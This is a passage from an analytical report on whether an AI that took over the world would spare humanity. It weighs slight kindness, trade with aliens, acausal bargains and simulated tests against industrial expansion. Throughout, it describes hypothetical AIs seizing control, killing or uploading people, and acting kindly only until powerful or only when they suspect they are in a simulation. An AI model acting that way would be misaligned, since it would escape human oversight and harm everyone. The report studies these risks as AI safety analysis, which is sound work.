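Other commenters thought that humans did have a special claim, because AI came from them and because they already exist. An AI has to decide what happens to existing people, even if it decides to leave them alone, but it can ignore creatures that it might create. On this view, the likelihood that Arnault would choose some random purpose costing $77 is the wrong test, because he doesn't have to consider most purposes.

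One commenter proposed a different story. You start a company that earns $77 a year. Arnault takes it over against your will and builds it into a business earning $170 billion a year, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. In this version, people would be asking the AI to let them keep something they already have. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree, though he accepted that a superintelligence might not.

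History gives this argument only limited support. Yudkowsky's essay mentions the Native Americans, who already had their land when Europeans arrived. Europeans took it because they could gain more from the land than from trading with the people on it. Farmers likewise cleared forests where wild animals already lived. Prior possession has protected the weak mainly where the strong saw it as a reason for restraint, or where they didn't much want what the weak had. Both are true of Arnault, who has a human sense of what he owes to someone he has ruined and would not notice losing $77. An AI would notice losing a billionth of its resources just as little, but it might not have that sense of obligation.

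Another commenter guessed that Arnault would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species, and most people would guess the same. Saving one bird species costs about ten billionths of world output. That is a larger fraction than $77 is of Arnault's fortune, but it is still tiny. Yet humanity pays the full amount for some species and little or none for others, depending largely on whether somebody happens to be fond of them.

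### National parks

Protected land looks like much better evidence of generosity. According to the *Protected Planet Report 2024*, from UNEP's conservation monitoring centre and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, governments had protected 17.6 percent of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4 percent of its seas. The Earth makes up about 0.2 percent of the mass of the solar system's planets. If an AI set aside the same share of that mass as governments have of land, it would set aside about eighty times what it would need to leave humanity the Earth.

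The commenter who invented GPT-100 had already attacked this comparison, writing that people set aside only occasional fragments of low value, mostly for their own enjoyment and only when it didn't cost too much. He added that nobody reserved Africa for its wild primates. Others answered that parks produce little because the law forbids production in them, and that people could make a lot of money by mining, logging or building cities there. Some American parks lie near large cities, where land is expensive.

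Both sides have a point about the value of protected land, but it can't settle the question. Even if protected land were worth only a hundredth as much per hectare as other land, people would still be giving up around 0.2 percent of the value of all land. That is about the same as the Earth's share of planetary mass and more than four million times its share of the Sun's light. Poor soil can't plausibly lower the land's value enough to close the gap with sunlight. The official percentage of land protected also overstates what people give up, because many protected areas allow farming, logging and settlement, but correcting for this would not close the gap either.

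The objection about motive is stronger. A park gives people clean water and somewhere to walk, and the government that creates it is partly buying those things for its citizens. The animals benefit because they need some of the same things visitors want. An AI would have no such use for the Earth unless it found people interesting. In the commenter's story, GPT-100 does want to study people, but it calculates that simulations would serve its research far better than a real planet, take much less energy, and let it reset humanity to 1999, before AI had contaminated the subject. It then has no reason to keep the reserve.

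Park managers also decide which animals live in a park by culling deer, reintroducing wolves and poisoning rats. Yudkowsky and Soares use this selectiveness to argue against the whole analogy with conservation in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of their book's online supplement. People rally to save pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little attention. Many people would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills half a million children a year. With better technology, people might also alter the parasitic wasps and flies whose larvae eat their way out of a living host, so that the larvae delivered an anesthetic or grew in plants instead.

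Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the human wish to preserve nature is mixed up with people's other desires, and that the same would be true of any similar wish in an AI. An AI might find certain human states of mind as repellent as people find the screwworm fly. It could then breed humans without loneliness, or without music, and believe it had preserved the species. They think an AI is very unlikely to have such a wish at all.

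### From people to another kind of mind

People give up more than a millionth of their resources for animals that can't repay them, so powerful beings can care slightly about weaker ones. Christiano's argument depends on this point, since Yudkowsky and Soares often write as though any concern at all were a strange accident. But people's concern doesn't lead them to protect animals reliably, even where protection costs only a few billionths of world output per species.

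The figures are totals for eight billion people, most of whom contribute very little. In Stray Dog Institute's survey, organizations in North America and Europe account for 94 percent of the spending, while Bollard reports that about 80 percent of farmed vertebrates live in Asia. Eight percent of the organizations account for 63 percent of the money. Humanity passes the test of a millionth because a minority of people care a great deal. An AI civilization might consist of one mind, or many copies of one mind, and would have no such minority unless its members differed as much as people do. If one person in a thousand supplied all the kindness in a society, a ruler chosen from it at random would usually have none.

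Christiano would answer that even a single mind has a mixture of preferences. He describes human preferences as having many parts that vary within a person as well as between people, and he thinks that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Spending data can't test that because they cover only human minds, which evolution shaped among relatives and neighbors, and an AI gets its preferences by a different process.

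Soares and Christiano also disagree about what motivates this spending, and the amounts people donate can't show who is right. Soares doubts that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could instead turn the fish into beings that understood friendship. Christiano thinks most people would ask the creatures they were trying to help, and stop if the creatures hated the idea.

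People can also care about individual animals without caring whether the species survives, or the reverse. One reader of the exchange wrote that he loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of his own money to end it, yet wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. Conservationists often have the opposite priorities, working hard to preserve a species while paying little attention to what its individual members want. An AI that felt about people as this reader feels about chickens might treat everyone alive gently but let humanity die out. One with a conservationist's outlook might be content to keep a few thousand people in a well-run reserve.

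## Judging whether slight concern would keep people alive

An AI that already held all the power would spare people out of concern only if it cared about them at all and acted on that concern. Ryan Greenblatt thinks both are likely. Nate Soares doubts that an AI would care in a way that helps anyone, and other critics think that an AI that cared slightly might still let everyone die.

### Whether an AI would care at all

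In their 2023 exchange, Paul Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness, as he defined it. He found it odd to be that confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans, who devote more than a millionth and are the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

His main argument is that a mind with many different preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose an AI's values have *n* independent parts of equal weight, each with a chance *q* of being kind. The chance that at least one of them is kind is

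1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If an AI's preferences have a trillion independent parts, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 63 percent. But if the parts fall into a thousand groups, and the parts in each group are either all kind or all unkind, the chance drops to one in a billion. Christiano's argument therefore needs many preferences that vary independently, and nobody knows how many of those an AI would have.

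Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a long series of accidents. People had to trade favors, weren't clever enough to track them exactly, lived mostly among allies, and understood others by imagining themselves in the others' place. As Christiano reads him, Yudkowsky gives aliens perhaps a 5 percent chance of being kind and AIs almost none.

Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten unrelated factors each made humans a little kinder, other minds probably have ten of their own. Many separate factors also tend to average out, so humans are less likely to be extreme. AIs have some obvious sources of kindness, since they learn by imitating people and do better in training when they treat people well. He thinks the differences between humans and AIs could lower the chance that AIs are kind to 50 percent or somewhat less, but not close to zero.

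Christiano accepts that human evolution and AI training differ in one important way. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness were a handicap in training, enough training would eventually remove it, but Christiano doubts that it usually is.

### Caring in the right way

Soares's reply mostly concerns what the AI would care about. He accepts that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences "in precisely the right way" might well give them an enjoyable future. But he thinks there are a great many ways to satisfy someone's preferences, and an AI is unlikely to choose the one people would want.

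In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The table lists six things they suggest it might do. The second column applies this report's narrower test of whether humanity would survive.

| What the AI does | Would humanity survive? |
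|---|---|
| Grants any wish within a small budget, with no safeguards | Only until somebody wishes for its destruction |
| Keeps people apart and grants each of them wishes | Yes, though most would ruin their minds or lives |
| Builds a small world and satisfies every desire, including cruel ones | Probably, with a great deal of suffering |
| Governs people forever by the values of the 2020s | Yes |
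| Counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms | Perhaps not |
| Uploads everyone and leaves them alone | Only if uploads count |

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples as illustrations, not predictions, and conclude that very few kinds of slight concern lead to a wonderful future. That seems right, but a wonderful future is a much higher standard than survival. In about half of the examples, humanity would survive in some form, even if many people would prefer extinction to surviving that way.

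Christiano's arguments during the exchange moved Soares some way towards this view. He came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing people alive but warp them in a direction it preferred. He still expected people to simply die, but was unsure whether he would put the chance of that above 90 percent.

Christiano thinks respect for people's preferences usually includes letting them run their own lives, which doesn't require a complete theory of what they would want if they were wiser. Another participant pointed out that a person who was afraid of ruining an alien species by helping it could leave it alone. An AI that took this attitude would still have to keep its industry from making the Earth uninhabitable, but it would not have to solve the puzzles about wishes.

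### Kindness learned from human writing

Much of this argument is about minds in general, but several people have objected that the first very powerful AIs will probably be built on language models, which learn by predicting human writing. Such a model can imitate roughly the range of kindness found in books and on the internet. Developers then train it to be helpful and harmless, which seems to make it kinder. Further training for other goals could undo this by rewarding the model for gaining power.

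The range of human behavior is a reason for caution. Human writing includes the words of saints and of mass murderers, and people are often kind only to their own group. A model that had learned to imitate all these people might treat the powerless in almost any way, depending on the circumstances. Critics also dispute whether a model's kind words come from a wish to be kind, as a person's usually do. One doubts that present models have preferences in that sense.

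Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, warn against treating an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time as 95 percent nice. It might behave well now because its options are limited, and very differently once it is clever enough to reshape the world. Any test that asks a model to choose between human lives and money, or between a few lives and many, has the same problem. The answers may show what the model prefers among familiar options, but a superintelligence would choose between all living people and billions of stars.

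A reader of Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes adds that a takeover would be evidence that training had gone badly. He thinks many things would have to go right to give an AI real concern for people, and that developers who managed all of them would probably have prevented the takeover too. If some trace of the developers' aims survived, he expects the AI would run crude simulations of humans praising its work.

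Greenblatt doesn't think slight concern requires that much success. He expects that an AI trained only to be a useful product would still have a reasonable chance of caring slightly about people, just as evolution happened to give people some respect for other creatures. One critic replied that alignment would then be nearly solved, because developers would only have to strengthen the existing concern. That doesn't follow, because developers might have no reliable way to find the concern or to strengthen it without changing it.

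### Whether the concern would last

Even if the first powerful AIs cared slightly about people, that concern might disappear over many generations. The AIs would build other AIs, which would build others in turn, and those best at seizing resources would become the most common. The concern might survive if the AIs learned to cooperate first or if one of them quickly gained control of everything.

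Christiano replies that weak concern is hardly a disadvantage. Suppose one line of AIs diverts a millionth of its resources to people each time its industry doubles, while a rival line diverts nothing. After 100 doublings, both would be about 10^30 times their original size, and the first would be only a hundredth of a percent smaller than the second. Greenblatt adds that a patient AI could first do whatever it needed to stay competitive, then act on its other values.

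Delay is less useful here than for most goals, because the AI has to keep people alive in the meantime, and doing so during an all-out race might take far more than a millionth of its resources. AIs might also remove any value that could distract them from winning, however little it slowed them down.

### Existing people or better ones

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that people are safe if an AI enjoys having them around more than it would enjoy the "puppets" it could build from their bodies. An AI that liked humans might like its own improved version of them better. Sparing people would take few resources, but that doesn't protect them, because the AI could always use those resources to support the replacements.

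Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks kindness itself may lead to this. He expects that after long reflection he would probably not favor the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could exist instead. An AI might reach a similar conclusion and devote its concern to an idealized human. He speculates that a language model's ideal might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text.

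He compares this to how people's attitudes to gods have changed. Somebody in an earlier age might have been shocked that future people would do nothing for the spirits that make plants grow. Most people today no longer think those spirits exist, so they don't feel they have abandoned part of their morality. An AI with a better understanding of minds might likewise stop believing that "what humans want" is something it could satisfy.

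Christiano replied that this is mainly a claim about what any intelligent being would come to value, and so should apply to humans too. He doesn't believe that people would lose 99 percent of their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to reflect. Greenblatt asks what humans would do if they found aliens who wanted to go on living on their planet and refused to be turned into computers. He doubts that humans would do anything as bad as killing them.

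One critic responded by imagining a planet whose inhabitants believe that the best future is one in which they and their children all die and become paperclips. He predicts that many humans would want to stop them by force. This shows that human respect for others' preferences has limits. But the humans would be intervening to keep the inhabitants alive, so the example is weak evidence that humans would kill a species to improve on it.

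Whether people want to remake something they are fond of also depends on what it is. Someone who loves their country's culture would probably change much of it if they could rewrite every detail, perhaps until it was unrecognizable, but hardly anyone would want to take a friend apart and rebuild them to be more agreeable. An AI that cared about people the way someone cares about a culture would be dangerous even if it cared a lot, while slight concern might be enough to keep people alive if the AI cared about them as friends.

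### What a small weight buys

An AI that gives human survival a billionth of the weight in its values would not necessarily spend a billionth of its resources on it. Suppose it divides its resources among several uses, spending a fraction *x*ᵢ on each. The uses have weights *w*ᵢ, which add up to 1. If more resources always bring the same benefit, the AI's total value is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

and it does best by spending everything on the use with the largest weight. All the others get nothing. If each use instead brings less and less additional benefit as it gets more resources, the total might be

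*w*₁ log *x*₁ + *w*₂ log *x*₂ + …

The AI then does best by giving each use a share of resources equal to its weight, so a use with a billionth of the weight gets a billionth of the resources.

A critic of Greenblatt explains the first case with fruit. If peaches are worth $5 to him and apples 5 cents, he will buy only peaches, rather than buying apples 1 percent of the time, unless he also wants variety. He thinks Greenblatt has the default backwards, and that small motives normally achieve nothing unless the AI has some further feature that makes them affect its choices.

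Greenblatt replied that he isn't assuming diminishing returns. He uses "slight motive" to mean that the AI would actually give up between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. He would call the taste for apples a slight preference instead. He also points out that even people who mostly judge actions by their consequences would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

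This definition makes it much more likely that a slight motive would be enough, but it also makes the first condition harder to meet. It is easier to believe that an AI would have some fondness for people than that it would give up billions of stars for them. Anyone who uses Greenblatt's estimate for the first condition has to mean the stronger kind of concern.

The difference is clearer in terms of how much an AI would have to value each person. The commenter's AI, described earlier, values one life at a thousandth of a star. The table shows how long it and two AIs that care more would delay their expansion to save 8 billion people. All three are patient and value each additional star equally. The columns use the low and high ends of Toby Ord's estimate of the number of reachable stars.

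| Value of one human life | Longest delay with 10^21 stars | Longest delay with 10^23 stars |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of a star | 23 minutes | 14 seconds |
| One star | 16 days | 4 hours |
| 100 stars | 4.4 years | 16 days |

If sparing people takes a month, an AI would have to value each person at about 2 stars to accept the delay, or 190 stars if the higher estimate is right. Two stars for each of 8 billion people is only 16 trillionths of the lower total, well within the range that Greenblatt counts as a slight motive.

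The same degree of concern can therefore seem tiny or enormous depending on how we describe it. An AI whose concern grew with its wealth would accept the delay easily, however many stars there were. An AI whose concern for each person was fixed would become less willing to wait if it discovered that the universe was larger. The critic expects training by reward to produce fixed concern, while Greenblatt finds it quite natural for concern to grow with wealth.

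### Small preferences that pull the other way

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, asked why an AI with a trillionth of its values devoted to kindness would not have other human-like preferences of the same size, such as a desire to make its enemies suffer or to have arbitrary power over others. He wrote that, from a purely selfish point of view, he might prefer that a misaligned AI kill everyone rather than do whatever the sum of its desires recommended.

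Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. But he thinks spite is much less likely in AIs than in humans, because an AI gains nothing from it during training. Dai suggested that spite could still arise if developers train AIs to compete with one another, or if they try to teach AIs a sense of justice and produce a wish to punish.

A taste for cruelty would not usually cause extinction, because cruelty requires living victims. It would make survival worse, perhaps much worse than death. Dai worried that people who heard there was a 50 percent chance of dying in a takeover would imagine small utopias in the other 50 percent of cases. Christiano's figure doesn't imply that, since it accounts for many reasons besides kindness that people might survive.

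Other small preferences could lead an AI to kill people without malice. An AI trained as an assistant might slightly want to make the Earth's economy grow, save its ecosystems, cure cancer, or have plenty of rewarding work to do. A superintelligence that acted on any of these wishes might remove the people. The critic who described the fruit asks why we should expect an AI to act on its small wish to preserve humanity rather than on one of these.

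Greenblatt answers that the AI could often satisfy both its preference for keeping people alive and its other preference. It could turn the Earth into almost anything and still keep people alive elsewhere using very little of its resources. This works when the other preference is about the planet, but not when it is about the people themselves. An AI that wanted every human to obey the law perfectly might alter people's minds or replace them.

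One preference can also distort another. For example, people who want to preserve nature might still remove its worst cruelties. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that gives a little weight to all of people's values from one that has only some of those values. The first might help people once its other desires were satisfied. The second might lack a value that is essential to people, and spare resources wouldn't make it care about that value.

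Greenblatt accounts for these dangers separately in his notes for Redwood Research. He estimates that an AI's wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, adds about an 8 percent chance of very many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction. He keeps the figures low because he expects that an AI that reflected on a strange preference about humans would usually replace it with something less specific. But reflection could equally weaken a specific wish to keep today's humans alive.

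### Carrying out a very minor aim

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the forty-one stones comes from a parable in their book, in which intelligent aliens care intensely about having the correct number of stones in their nests. Such an alien might think it obvious that a rich and powerful species would keep forty-one stones in every home, since it could do so easily. People don't, and they leave countless other easy things undone, because they have no reason to do them.

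The example of bringing forty-one stones indoors is a good reply to the claim that an AI would spare people just because doing so would take few resources. It doesn't settle whether an AI would have a reason to spare them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* admits that at least one reader has probably brought in forty-one stones by now to show how varied human values are. People can become slightly interested in almost anything they hear about, and an AI trained on human writing would have been trained on a great deal of text about people wanting to stay alive.

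Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would acquire preferences this way. They suspect doing so is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past. They add that an AI that absorbed every idea in its training would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless something also made it favor the ideas that people like.

An AI that only slightly wanted to keep people alive might never get around to it, as people and organizations rarely get around to their smallest priorities. Greenblatt thinks an AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion might be better than they are at acting on such priorities. Planning where to put industry would already involve deciding what to do with the Earth, so the question of keeping people alive would come up without any special effort.

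One commenter goes further and argues that merely working out how much sunlight to leave people would probably use more of an AI's resources than the sunlight would provide. This is very hard to believe, because the sunlight that reaches the Earth in one second would power every human body for about two and a half days, and the AI would be deciding about billions of years of it. The commenter also argues that having people around would complicate all of the AI's later calculations. That could matter more, but an AI could avoid most of the complications by leaving people on one planet and planning around it.

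A slight preference might also get lost in a long series of decisions. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of choosing to preserve the Earth in a single decision. If its plan required ten such decisions and it made each one independently, it would preserve the Earth throughout only once in 10 billion attempts. This is a real concern for a system whose choices are partly random, but it applies less to an AI that sticks to one plan or builds the Earth's protection into its machines at the start.

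### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85 percent. He gives a 20 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough, because the AI was impatient, was competing with rivals or failed to act on it. This leaves

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or around a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

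The 85 percent includes motives from trade as well as the AI's own concern. In the discussion, Greenblatt gives roughly a 50 percent chance that an AI would be slightly kind in the necessary sense, and he thinks trade is somewhat more likely to provide a motive. If the two were independent, trade would need a 70 percent chance of providing a motive to bring the total to 85 percent. With kindness alone, the calculation above would give only 40 percent.

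He then makes two adjustments in people's favor. First, he thinks there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for them, which would overcome many of the obstacles. This lowers the 20 percent to about 15. Second, the AI might not want to expand its industry quickly. He ends with a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

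After adding hostile motives and deaths in the takeover itself, Greenblatt reaches about a 25 percent chance of extinction, given that an AI takes over. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects around 35 percent of people to die on average. Expected deaths are therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51,

which he rounds to 50 percent.

The reader who mentioned the simulated praise shares much of Greenblatt's reasoning but puts the first step at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He gives about 1 percent to concern left over from training, and most of the rest to trade with aliens. The next table shows how much this changes the result if an AI with no motive to spare people always causes their extinction, as Greenblatt says industrial expansion would. It keeps Greenblatt's estimates for hostile motives, deaths in the takeover, and average deaths when humanity survives.

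| Chance of at least a small motive | Chance that it exists and is enough | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 percent (Greenblatt) | 68 percent | 22 percent | 50 percent |
| 50 percent (kindness alone) | 40 percent | 54 percent | 70 percent |
| 15 percent (critic's high figure) | 12 percent | 86 percent | 91 percent |
| 10 percent (critic's low figure) | 8 percent | 91 percent | 94 percent |

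The extinction risk in the first row is slightly below Greenblatt's rounded 25 percent, so the assumptions reproduce his result fairly well. They may overstate the risk in the lower rows, because an AI with no interest in people might also have no interest in rapid expansion. If only a little over half of the AIs without a sufficient motive caused extinction through industry, which is the overall proportion in Greenblatt's figures, the critic's total would be a little over 50 percent.

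The second step affects the estimate less. If the chance that a small motive fails rose from 20 to 50 percent, Greenblatt's 68 percent would fall to about 43, whereas the critic's figures for the first step lower it to 8 or 12. But the two steps are not really independent, because someone who counts any trace of fondness as a motive can defend 85 percent for the first step but then has to expect many more failures at the second.

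Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether the chance of extinction is his estimate or 90 percent, since both are terrible and people lose control of the future either way. Christiano similarly considers a 50 percent chance that a takeover kills everyone practically as alarming as a 95 percent chance. Dai disagrees, because someone who expects to die of old age might accept a 50 percent risk in exchange for a much longer life but refuse a 95 percent risk.

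## Counting payment from other parties

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else paid it to. The payment would have to be worth more to the AI than what it gave up, so a deal is more plausible if sparing people takes few resources. Someone compensating the AI for half the universe would need about as many resources as the AI has, but someone replacing a billionth of its resources could have far fewer. The payer might be humanity itself, aliens that the AI met later, or people in another world where AI had turned out well.

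### What people could sell

The usual argument that people could pay their own way rests on the law of comparative advantage, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia gains even though it makes both goods faster than Sylvania does.

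But Freedonia gains only one hour from trade, so it would do better to seize Sylvania's fields if that saved it two. Ricardo's arithmetic doesn't rule this out, because it compares trading only with leaving each other alone. Trade also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can earn a living. If Sylvania's people could work no more than 40 hours, they would fall short even with trade. Horses were in this position once cars arrived, because their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

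To be worth feeding, a person would have to produce something the AI valued more than the 2,000 watts of electricity it could get from the sunlight that grows their food. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do more with that energy than a superintelligence could.

### Selling people to aliens

An AI that spread through space might meet other civilizations, and some of them might want to buy people. In the comments on David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Soares imagines a surviving humanity that offers a star to each AI it meets in exchange for copies of the species that built that AI. An AI that expected such offers would have a reason to keep copies of its creators.

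Suppose storing everyone's brain scans takes resources that an AI values at a thousandth of a star. Storing them is then worthwhile if the AI has a better than 1 in 1,000 chance of selling them for a star. But if keeping people alive on Earth delays the AI's expansion by a month, it loses at least 15 billion stars, far more than the one star a buyer would offer. The prospect of a sale is therefore a much better reason to scan people before killing them than to spare them. In that case, humanity would go extinct and return only if a buyer chose to bring it back.

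Soares expects that life after such a sale would more likely be strange than pleasant, since aliens might want human minds for their own purposes. Greenblatt points out that an AI can copy uploads for free, so selling them to one buyer wouldn't necessarily prevent a sale to a kinder one. He thinks that running the uploads decently would take far less than 10^−25 of the universe's resources, and that much of the total resources needed would go to saving people in the first place.

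### Ten planets for one

In Matolcsi's proposal, the buyers would be humans who have built a superintelligence that shares their aims and, together with it, settled a large part of the universe. They would use a small share of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations would have to be good enough to fool a young AI that can take over its world but hasn't yet made itself much more capable. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, they could use real planets surrounded by fake stars.

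When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch to see whether it prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leaves people alone. It must also change its own code so that it will never harm people and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and it must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, but if it doesn't, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

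An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the chance it assigns to being in one. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one, the Earth, if it isn't. An AI that values all planets equally does better by sparing people when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

or when *p* is greater than 1/11, about 9 percent. If sparing people costs *c* and the simulators pay *b*, the threshold is *c*/(*b* + *c*).

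The earliest version of this idea that Matolcsi knows of is Rolf Nelson's 2007 post on the SL4 message board. The idea also appears briefly in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

Ten planets is an arbitrary figure, and the threshold changes a great deal with the price and the payment.

| What the AI gives up if its world is real | What it gets if it is in a simulation | Chance of simulation needed |
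|---|---|---|
| One planet | Ten planets | 9 percent |
| One planet | Two planets | 33 percent |
| A month's delay (at least 15 billion stars) | Ten planets | Almost 100 percent |
| A hundred-millionth of its resources | A ten-millionth of the simulators' resources | 9 percent |

Matolcsi would give two planets to an AI that left only some people alive and free. The last row, which assumes that both sides control equal resources, is his answer to the problem of delay. He estimates that a one-year delay would make an AI lose at most a hundred-millionth of its resources, even with aliens expanding towards it from 100 million light-years away. If such aliens surrounded it and their frontiers moved at nearly the speed of light, the loss would be about three times as large. A ten-millionth would still cover this loss, but the threshold would rise to 23 percent.

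He would also pay two planets to an AI that found it necessary to kill everyone but kept them running as uploads. This offer could lead an AI that had no need to kill anyone to upload them anyway. If uploading people took almost none of its resources, it can expect 2*p* planets from uploading them and 10*p* − (1 − *p*) from leaving them alive, so leaving them alive is better only if *p* is above 1/9. An AI that put the chance of a simulation at 10 percent would pass the original threshold and still prefer to upload everyone, unless the simulators refused to pay for uploads when the AI could have left people alive.

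### The same bargain without simulations

Suppose there are 100 worlds like ours. Humans succeed in 10 of them, AIs take over in the other 90, and each successful civilization runs one simulation. There are then 10 simulated AIs and 90 real ones, so an AI that can't tell which it is has a 10 percent chance of being simulated. If every AI spares its humans, the real AIs give up 90 planets and the simulated AIs receive 100.

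Instead of running simulations, the successful civilizations could work out what the AIs in the other worlds want and do it on 100 of their own planets, provided those AIs spare their humans. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, has the same net gain. This is acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do.

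A simpler case shows why an agent might act on such a prediction. Two copies of one program, running in separate rooms, will make the same choice when they face the same problem. Each can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will too, although neither affects the other. Civilizations that reason alike are in a similar position. If people here would give up resources to rescue others, that is evidence that people elsewhere would do the same for them.

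Greenblatt describes this as insurance. He imagines three planets, each with an independent 50 percent chance of an AI takeover. The people on each planet would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed, so they all agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the others to spare the people there. The agreement lowers each population's chance of being killed from 50 percent to 12.5 percent, because they die only if AIs take over all three planets.

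Soares doubts that capable civilizations would join such an insurance arrangement. He thinks humanity looks much like a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumor, and nobody would share cancer insurance with that person. Greenblatt answers that people would want to sign up before they knew who was going to smoke. He expects that even if the problem is very hard, more than one in a thousand civilizations that now look about as competent as ours would keep control. If rescuing each of the others took a billionth of one civilization's resources, each survivor would have to use about a millionth of its own.

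Matolcsi would still run real simulations, and many of them, because some AIs might ignore benefits in places they can't affect. To an AI that just adds up expected planets, a million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth the same as one that gives it ten million. But a young AI might reason less abstractly and respond to the fact that most AIs in its situation are simulated.

### Soares's objections

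Matolcsi was replying to Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, an essay against several such schemes. Soares argued that an AI won't give half the universe to people who would pay it less than half in return, and that people can't pay it out of the share it gives them. Matolcsi accepts both points. He proposes asking for one planet and offering more than one in return, paid from worlds where humans succeeded without the AI's help.

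Soares made his main objections to this version in comments. One is that the successful worlds may be too rare. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin flip splits reality into two branches, each with half the weight of the original. If 75 flips all had to land the right way for humanity to succeed, the successful branches would have a combined weight of

(1/2)^75 ≈ 3 × 10^−23.

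Ord estimates that between 10^21 and 10^23 stars are within reach. If the survivors gave all of them away, this would be worth between a fortieth of a star and about three stars to the AIs in the failed branches.

Someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of success doesn't have to think that it succeeds in 20 percent of branches. The outcome may already be practically settled, and the 20 percent may only express that person's uncertainty about what it is. This problem doesn't arise for Greenblatt's three planets because their fates are independent, whereas Soares expects civilizations like ours mostly to fail together.

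Matolcsi replies that the branches could have split off earlier, since a civilization that diverged from ours 200 years ago could still be similar enough to make the same offer. Soares agrees that 75 coin flips could change a great deal if they happened 50 years ago, because they could determine who was born. But he says there may be hardly any survivors who split off recently enough to care about us in particular, while the more common survivors who split off long ago have many more doomed populations to rescue.

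Greenblatt and Matolcsi also think that Soares's career counts against such extreme odds. Greenblatt supposes that the risk of takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. Quantum chance could easily have prevented his birth, so a single coin flip decades ago could change the outcome in at least that fraction of branches. That is trillions of times more than 3 parts in 10^23. Soares replied that he had meant 75 flips as the point at which survivors could no longer buy a star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. He still guessed that if the Earth is doomed, saving it now would take more than 75 flips.

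One in 10 billion would still be very low odds for a trade. The table shows what fraction of their resources the survivors would have to spend to compensate the AIs in all the failed branches for a delay, assuming that each branch has the same resources and that the AIs are patient.

| Share of branches in which humans succeed | To cover a month's delay | To cover a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.4 parts in 10^10 | 1.6 parts in 10^9 |
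| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 parts in 10^8 | 1.8 parts in 10^7 |
| 1 in a million | 1.5 parts in 100,000 | 1.8 parts in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 15 percent | More than they have |
| 1 in 2^75 | More than they have | More than they have |

The most important factor in this calculation is how few resources it takes to spare people. If it took a thousandth of an AI's resources, the survivors would need to succeed in at least one branch in a thousand, even if they gave up all their own resources.

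Soares also objected that the survivors would not know what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors could hardly work out which AI had killed people in each of the other branches. Simulations avoid this problem because each simulated AI can do what it likes with its ten planets. Matolcsi thinks the survivors could also manage without simulations by choosing goals at random, in proportion to how often AIs have them. If one AI in a thousand wants obelisks, one payment in a thousand goes to obelisks, and an AI that wants them gets the same return as any other.

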